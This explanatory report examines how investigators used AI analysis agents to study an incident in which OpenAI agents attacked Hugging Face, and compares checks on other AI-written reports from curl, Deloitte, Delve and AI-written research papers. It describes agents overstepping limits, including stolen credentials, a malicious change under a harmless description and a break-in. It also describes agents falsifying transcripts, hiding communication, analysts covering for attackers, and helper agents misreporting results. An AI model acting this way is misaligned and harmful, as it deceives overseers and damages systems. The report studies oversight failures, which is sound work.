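The investigators ran twelve of these searches on the full set of transcripts. If GPT-5.6 Sol missed an entry in the first step, the entry was unlikely to appear in the write-up, and the investigators had little chance of noticing the omission.

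### How the investigators judged the pages

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the team tried to check the most important claims by hand. The team also told the agents to present their arguments and evidence clearly enough for a person to follow. He half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation" and wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

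Wijk and colleagues found spot checks difficult because a single message or a few lines of reasoning rarely made sense without a lot of context. The write-ups were also long and hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

The OpenAI agents had developed their own jargon too. During the first two visits, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a large project. On the third visit, they learned it was an agent's name, usually belonging to one that had coordinated hundreds of others. Checking that a quoted message existed would not have revealed this mistake, because the messages made sense under either reading.

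The investigators mostly read passages that an analysis agent had picked out, so they could easily miss an important passage that the agent had left out. They also read some randomly chosen passages and some that OpenAI's researchers pointed out, which gave them a limited check on the agents' choices.

The investigators didn't have time to read everything the agents wrote. For two of the twelve searches, on large joint projects and on team structures, they read and used little of the analysis. They published other results with a warning. For example, an analysis agent examined why 100 agents joined the attack and found that 97 wanted information about the test's scoring or access to it. The investigators reported this figure but added that they had no time to inspect the classifications carefully. With that warning, readers can give the figure less weight than a result that a person had checked.

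In another case, GPT-5.6 Terra, a related model that sorted messages by topic, often confused two categories, so the investigators reported them as one. This gave readers less detail, but it avoided a distinction the model couldn't make reliably.

### Errors, leniency and possible deception

Wijk and colleagues worried most directly about mistakes they had not caught. An analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early draft of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent reported several made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A reviewer could catch the missing data by comparing the number of records behind the figure with the number in the dataset. The made-up differences would be harder to catch, because the reviewer would have to look at both sets of transcripts.

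The searches also missed things. A search for places where the agents had communicated outside the main message board overlooked a method that turned up in a separate search for deleted messages. An empty result from this kind of search is therefore weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

Better instructions to the analysis agents helped somewhat, but the investigators believe a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. This is an informed opinion, since they had no human analysts do the same work for comparison.

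A second worry was that the AI analysts' slant had influenced the investigators' impressions. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk described the AI analysis as "very credulous" in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express.

In one case, an OpenAI agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private projects, under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the incident, and it was even more lenient. It suggested that the first agent might have overstated the problem, because the other agents involved had given the attacker approval on the message board.

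Albergotti compared this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers had approved the job. The second opinion was a poor safeguard because it came from the same model. An opinion from another developer's model might have been less likely to reflect the attackers' point of view, but nobody tested this.

This leniency matters most for the finding that agents rarely seemed motivated to hide their actions from people. The finding came largely from GPT-5.6 Sol's searches, and an analyst that accepts an agent's excuses will report too little deception. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression as the investigators, but the investigators warned that they could have missed stronger examples. They also worried that the analysts may have made the agents' teamwork sound more impressive than it was.

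The third worry was that the analysts might have lied. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. The rest of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model. The investigators feared that reading about agents helping one another might make an analysis agent more likely to cover for them. They noticed no lies, but they weren't confident that they would have detected one. Greenblatt wrote that the investigators had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the analysts.

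In *digital pantograph*, Sloan points out that a devious model could claim to have read all the messages and found nothing. Counting the files the model opened would not reveal that it had found something and left it out.

The investigators could publish only the mistakes they caught, so the case can't provide an error rate. A shorter list could have meant more accurate analysts or less observant investigators. The case also involved mainly one model. The material was unusually difficult and the investigators were in a great hurry, so analysis agents might do better on an ordinary audit. But the case shows that expert reviewers can overlook serious errors for some time, even when they can open the transcripts and question the developer's staff. A client who receives only the finished report would be much less likely to notice them.

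### Checks that worked

The most useful check showed that the investigators were missing most of the evidence. On their second visit, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and had an analysis agent look for the transcript where each was written. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found six. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and traced about a quarter of them.

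All these results pointed to the same conclusion, even though the first search had missed half of the messages it could have found. The investigators warned in their second draft that they could be missing important events. OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and collected about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had.

On the third visit, the investigators traced another 100 random messages. For 93 of them, the analysis agent found the exact action that wrote the message. For six more, it identified the likely author but not the action, often because part of the transcript was missing. It could not find an author for the last one.

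The investigators concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. One message in 100 was untraced, so the share could plausibly be as low as about 95%, and "well over 95%" is a best estimate, not a minimum. They also concluded that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of the board's activity, which was consistent with a separate estimate of how much had been lost when agents' computing environments reset.

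An AI analyst also did this tracing, but its answers were easy to check. If it claimed that a particular action wrote a particular message, a person could open the transcript and compare the two. There is no equally quick way to check a claim that agents rarely tried to deceive people.

The investigators also had to work out when each action happened, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. An analysis agent wrote software that looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, and estimated the times in between. OpenAI then retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. The software was right to within a few seconds for the ten whose times it had read from the transcript, and to within a few minutes for the ten whose times it had estimated.

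In a larger test, each known time was hidden in turn and estimated from the others. Of about 139,000 estimates, half were within about 12 seconds of the known time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to occur close together, so the test shows less about how accurate the estimates are in long stretches without any. It also couldn't have revealed a mistake that affected all the known times equally, such as reading them in the wrong time zone, so OpenAI's 20 exact times were valuable, despite their small number, because they could reveal such a mistake.

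These checks tested whether the records were complete and in the right order, not whether every entry was true. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications, but they couldn't rule out subtler tampering.

The analysts' successes and failures fit a pattern that METR had described in its *Progress Report* (May 2026), after studying the most capable internal models at four large AI companies. METR found that when progress was easy to verify, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment or an understanding of adversaries. On hard tasks, agents also routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority in order to finish or appear to finish.

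A traced message or an extracted time is easy to verify, but deciding what a group of hostile agents was trying to achieve requires strategic judgment. METR studied models from February and March, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, so the May finding doesn't directly measure the analysts in this case. But the investigators reached a similar view of their own analysts. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they acknowledged in their report that AI agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

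### OpenAI's control over the investigation

The investigators depended on OpenAI for the transcripts, the message board and the exact times. They could ask for more data but couldn't retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it had not redacted the transcripts.

OpenAI also set the period under investigation and agreed with the investigators on seven questions to investigate. These did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how the agents later broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers.

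OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report before publication. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, although the private version had more than 100. It also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

Some of the criticism came from people close to the investigation. In the New York Times report that The Indian Express republished, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the investigation covered only a small part of what had happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the break-in at OpenAI probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, argued that outsiders can inspect AI systems just as they can inspect nuclear and aircraft systems, despite concerns about intellectual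 property.

The terms also fell short of METR's own proposal for such investigations. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported, METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

Wijk and colleagues could answer such concerns by pointing to what they disclosed. They state at the start of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. But they stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data when asked.

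This disclosure helps readers, but they still have to trust the investigators' judgment about which redactions were important. METR had obtained better terms for its study of the four companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the companies had no right to approve publication, although they could redact their own non-public information or withdraw without an announcement.

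OpenAI's control over access probably affected the findings more than its redactions did. After the first visit, the investigators offered OpenAI a choice between providing much more data and publishing sooner with clear warnings about what was missing. OpenAI chose to work with the existing data because the full request would have taken much more time. It later changed course and arranged the third visit, without which the report would have missed much of how the agents organised themselves.

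However, OpenAI did provide the data after the investigators had written plainly that their evidence was incomplete. A company that only wanted a favourable report could have published the second draft and used the gaps to cast doubt on the draft's conclusions.

The argument over access has continued. In November 2026, OpenAI announced assessments by METR and three other organisations. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, objected that one of the assessors, Apollo Research, would spend four months inside the company but could speak only to staff OpenAI selected. More time would help assessors check their AI analysts' work, but they would still struggle to find out what OpenAI had withheld.

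### Whether people could have done it without AI

Wijk and colleagues say that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. Even 30 people working full-time would have needed more than a year to read the transcripts, and they would then have had to combine what they had read.

Part of the problem, however, was the schedule OpenAI set. With more time, the investigators could have used AI to search all the transcripts and still read a small random sample in full. An average transcript would take about 50 hours to read at the length Albergotti estimated. Three people could read 20 of them in about eight weeks, or faster if they skimmed long software outputs.

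They could then have compared their own notes with the analysts' accounts of the same 20 transcripts. This would have given them an estimate, missing from the published investigation, of how often the analysts missed or misjudged something important. Twenty transcripts would be too few to reveal rare errors, but probably enough to show whether the leniency towards the attackers was common.

Reading whole transcripts would also have helped the investigators decide what to look for. Sloan argues that a person who reads documents comes up with new questions, while an AI system asked to read them answers the questions it is given. The case only partly supports him, because an agent that searched the transcripts for anything interesting found real conflicts between the OpenAI agents, though many of its other claims were wrong.

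## AI-written reports judged by maintainers, clients and researchers

Most people who receive an AI-written report have far less help judging it than the investigators at OpenAI. Four other groups had to rely on whatever checks they had: programmers who received reports of security flaws, a government department that bought a welfare review, companies that bought security audits, and researchers who graded AI-written papers.

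None of these reports was a safety audit of an AI model. The security reports come closest, because a report of a software flaw, like a red-team finding, describes how an attacker could make a system misbehave. These cases were not controlled experiments, so they can show which check exposed a fault but not how often that check would expose faults elsewhere.

### The flood of security reports at curl

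Many apps and devices use curl, a free program and code library, to transfer data over the internet. The project began paying people who reported genuine security flaws in 2019. Stenberg (2025), its lead developer, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 such flaws by July 2025. But only about 5% of that year's submissions had turned out to be genuine, a much lower share than before.

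About 20% of the submissions were what Stenberg calls AI slop, worthless reports that AI had plainly written. He suspected that AI had written some of the other bad reports too, but couldn't tell for certain. Three or four members of the seven-person security team examined each report, for between half an hour and three hours. Even at half an hour each, they would spend roughly 30 to 40 hours on false reports for every genuine flaw, and some members had perhaps three hours a week for curl.

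The maintainers learned to recognise the style of AI-written reports. Slides by Stenberg list the signs as excessive politeness, perfect English, dashes and words capitalised to sound serious. A summary of Stenberg's talk *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop* adds invented function names and false alarms about ordinary functions. An invented function name is much better evidence than politeness, because a maintainer can search the code to confirm that the function doesn't exist.

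In May 2025, Stenberg began requiring reporters to say whether they had used AI, and banned anyone who submitted slop. He wrote in a post, quoted by the software blogger Willison (2025), that the project had not seen a single valid report made with AI help. The rules didn't work well, because reporters soon stopped admitting that they had used AI, and banned reporters could open new accounts. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

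According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, bad reports were still increasing at that point, although Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. The reports improved from March 2026. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every security report now involved AI. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, about 15–16% of reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, and there were roughly twice as many reports as before.

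Ending the rewards may have driven away people who submitted reports for money, but better AI models probably contributed too. In an informal poll, maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend.

When most AI-written reports were false, maintainers had reason to doubt a report written in polite, perfect English. That cue became useless once nearly all reports, including the good ones, read that way. A laboratory that trains its reviewers to spot bad AI-written audits by their style could find the training out of date within a year.

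### How maintainers judge the better reports

In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source software for security flaws, sent curl 45 vulnerability reports in one email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes how the maintainers judged them over the following days. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three weren't bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

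The scanner had therefore found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases (91%) but had correctly called it a vulnerability in only five (11%). The second figure depends partly on the judges, because curl had recently raised its standard for minor vulnerabilities. Counts in safety reports likewise depend on how terms such as "deception" are defined, so readers need the definitions as well as the counts.

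Many AI-assisted reports to curl include a reproducer, a small program or set of instructions that triggers the problem. This can quickly settle whether the problem is real. On 15 September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find a serious flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. She supplied a packaged environment for reproducing the attack, and the maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that they brought the next release forward to fix it.

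A reproducer shows that something can happen, but not that it matters. Stenberg complains that AI models combine curl's options in bizarre ways that no real application would, then report the result as a vulnerability. An auditing agent could similarly produce a genuine transcript of a model disabling its monitor, but only in a scenario that no customer would create. To judge whether the finding matters, the reader would need both the transcript and a reason to expect such conditions in practice.

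A reproducer cannot support a reassuring claim, such as that a model never sabotages its work. Safety audits are also likely to contain different errors from bug reports. Stenberg says researchers almost never understate a flaw in curl, because people who find flaws want them to be important. An auditor who depends on a developer for future work has an incentive to understate them.

Accurate reports can also exhaust reviewers. By April 2026, Stenberg was spending hours a day on them, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026). The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July so that they could rest. The reports are often hundreds of lines long and repetitive, so Stenberg prefers those that open with a short explanation of the problem written by a person. He has only praise for Aisle, a company whose AI tools and skilled staff have found 35 published vulnerabilities in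 curl.

Since 26 October 2026, curl has required people to submit reports of minor vulnerabilities on its public issue tracker, where outsiders can help assess them and challenge the maintainers' verdicts. Most safety evaluators couldn't publish findings this early, but they could let a second group see which findings the first reviewers dismissed.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

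In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a report it had bought from the consultancy Deloitte for A$440,000 (US$290,000). The report examined the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. It contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment (Newsday, 2025).

Deloitte and the department both missed the errors. Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found them after publication. According to Accounting Times, he noticed more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues. Anyone could have searched for the references, but Rudge had reason to doubt them because he knew his colleagues' work. Most readers don't have that reason, and in the experiment with ChatGPT's answers, people checked the citations of only about one answer in ten.

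Deloitte was investigating the report less than a month after its publication, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of an Australian Financial Review article. In early October, the department replaced the report with a version that had a rewritten reference list and more than a dozen deletions. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) reported that Deloitte admitted using generative AI and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

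Rudge was not satisfied with the new version. He told Futurism that Deloitte had replaced invented references with several new ones instead of one real one each. In PQ Magazine's *AI errors ‘star’ in Deloitte report*, he argues that nobody can trust the recommendations because the analysis behind them used a flawed method that Deloitte did not disclose at first.

An invented reference shows that nobody checked it, which is a good reason to doubt the rest, though the claim attached to it may still be true. If an author then finds new sources for the same claim, the reader should ask what the claim was originally based on. The correction also removed the most visible warning sign, so someone who read only the October version would have had less reason to question the analysis. An evaluator who corrects a safety report should therefore keep the earlier version available and explain what changed.

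### The allegations against Delve

The start-up Delve marketed AI-powered help with security and privacy certification. One of the main certificates is SOC 2, an audit report that companies show customers as evidence that they protect data. In some SOC 2 audits, the auditor has to judge whether the company's safeguards worked throughout an observation period.

In March 2026, an anonymous author called DeepDelver accused Delve of supplying fake audits. In *Delve*, DeepDelver claims to work for one of a few hundred clients who, about two months earlier, had received an email about their audit reports. The sender told them that a publicly accessible spreadsheet had exposed the reports, and alleged that the reports were fraudulent.

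IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) sets out the main accusations. DeepDelver alleges that the audits had conclusions before their observation periods ended, and rated safeguards as effective without evidence of access reviews, logging or tests of how the company would respond to an attack. Delve denies this, saying that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

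Much of the alleged evidence came from comparing reports. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, published on a little-known website, states that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and shared a typo. This alone is compatible with Delve's explanation, because companies using the same template will share its wording and mistakes. Identical test results for companies with different systems would be harder to explain.

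The dates could be stronger evidence, since an auditor can't know in July whether a safeguard will keep working through December. But Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, on a trade blog, describes the leaked documents as drafts. An auditor might fill a draft with expected conclusions and correct them later. To settle this, an investigator would need the final reports, the dated evidence and the auditors' working papers.

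A client could have checked its report against what it knew had happened, such as whether anyone had tested its response to an attack. Its customers relied on the certificate but couldn't make that check, and a reader with only one report couldn't have seen that others were nearly the same. Regulators who receive safety reports from many developers could look for repeated findings and ask for the evidence behind them.

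Inc. reports that several clients have announced they are moving to Delve's rivals. The case is the least certain example of AI-written reports, because the accusations are about pre-written text and missing evidence, regardless of whether a language model wrote the text.

### Research papers that their best-informed readers rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked experts to judge AI-written work on questions they had just spent months studying. The researchers took one question from each of two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 in model credits, and computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

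The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to fix only one software bug. But both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

One agent had to find out whether researchers can measure and control a model's personality traits by changing its weights. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute rejected its paper partly because the agent had picked traits such as "formal" and "cheerful" without a principled reason. The agent also trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, so a model could score well by repeating the vocabulary. Africa added that the writing was so heavily hedged that it was often unclear what the agent had done.

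The other agent had to design an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should sound when new data make the model less accurate. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto knew from his own work that those signals fail, but he didn't accept that a few failures established a general rule. He also recognised the agent's alternative method as a version of existing work, and noticed that the main text and an appendix gave different descriptions of it.

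Checking the records would not have exposed most of these faults. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and the raw calls to the model, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make the papers look better. Helper agents had invented or misreported results five times, but the agent in charge caught every case. The agents supplied code for reproducing their results, and Nguyen praised his agent's paper for its honest account of its limitations.

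A safety report could be just as honest and overgeneralize in the same way. For example, an auditing agent might see no sabotage in five kinds of scenario and conclude that the model would not sabotage anything in any other kind.

AI reviewers noticed many of the faults the experts found, including the hand-picked traits and the word counts. The agents' own review step never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, but it listed serious problems alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Both papers were poor, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good work or reject everything.

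The experts may have judged the papers harshly because they knew an AI system had written them, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were both co-authors of the study. Some of the team had also publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Still, the experts gave specific reasons that others can check. When the researchers repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw many of the same failures. Two questions are too few to show how agents perform on research in general, and the team plans to test more papers and stronger models.

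### Which check exposes which fault

| Report | Who found the fault or confirmed the claim | What they relied on | How long it took | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security reports to curl | The maintainers | Reproducers and knowledge of the code | Hours to days | No more rewards, and public handling of minor reports |
| Deloitte's welfare review | An outside academic | References that did not exist | Weeks after publication | A partial refund and a corrected version |
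| Audits linked to Delve (alleged faults) | An anonymous author | Comparison of leaked reports | Months after the leak | Some clients left, and Delve denies the claims |
| AI-written research papers | Authors of the original studies | Knowledge of the methods and earlier work | Days | Two rejections and plans for more tests |

A reproducible demonstration would have done little to expose Deloitte's invented quotation, and a search for missing references would not have revealed the circular measurement in the paper on personality traits. Experts can miss things too. Africa and Nguyen could see that a conclusion didn't follow, but they would have needed the logs to know whether the agents had run the experiments.

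A reviewer of a safety report could start with the easiest check, which is whether a few of the cited transcripts exist and match the report's description of them. If they don't, the reviewer can return the report without using an expert's time. If they do, the reviewer could try to reproduce some of the reported failures. An expert could then concentrate on whether the scenarios support the conclusion, which the first two checks can't establish.

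### Reports that nobody caught

A list of known cases leaves out every faulty report that readers accepted. Deloitte's errors were found because the report was public and someone who knew the cited academics read it. The accusations against Delve followed a leak. A confidential safety report may never reach such a reader. Futurism, citing the Financial Times, reported that Britain's six largest accounting firms had not formally monitored how AI affected the quality of their audits. The firms themselves may therefore not know how many errors they have missed.

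Successes can mislead in the same way. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the ones that get in. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has about a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted. A company could do the same with AI-run audits by publishing only those that went well.

The figures from curl are more informative because they cover all submissions, including the bad ones. But they can't show how many real flaws the maintainers wrongly dismissed.

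An organisation could estimate how many faulty reports it misses by asking two people to review the same set independently. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 faulty reports, the second finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second reviewer caught half of the first reviewer's 12, so it is reasonable to guess that the second reviewer catches half of all faulty reports. If so, the set contains about 20. Together the reviewers found 16, so they both missed about four.

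Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It works only if a flawed report that one reviewer catches is no more or less likely to be caught by the other. If both reviewers look only for invented references, they might find the same 10 reports and conclude that they had missed none, even if another 30 had unsound conclusions. If one checks only references and the other only reasoning, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will probably be too high. Both should therefore do a full review.
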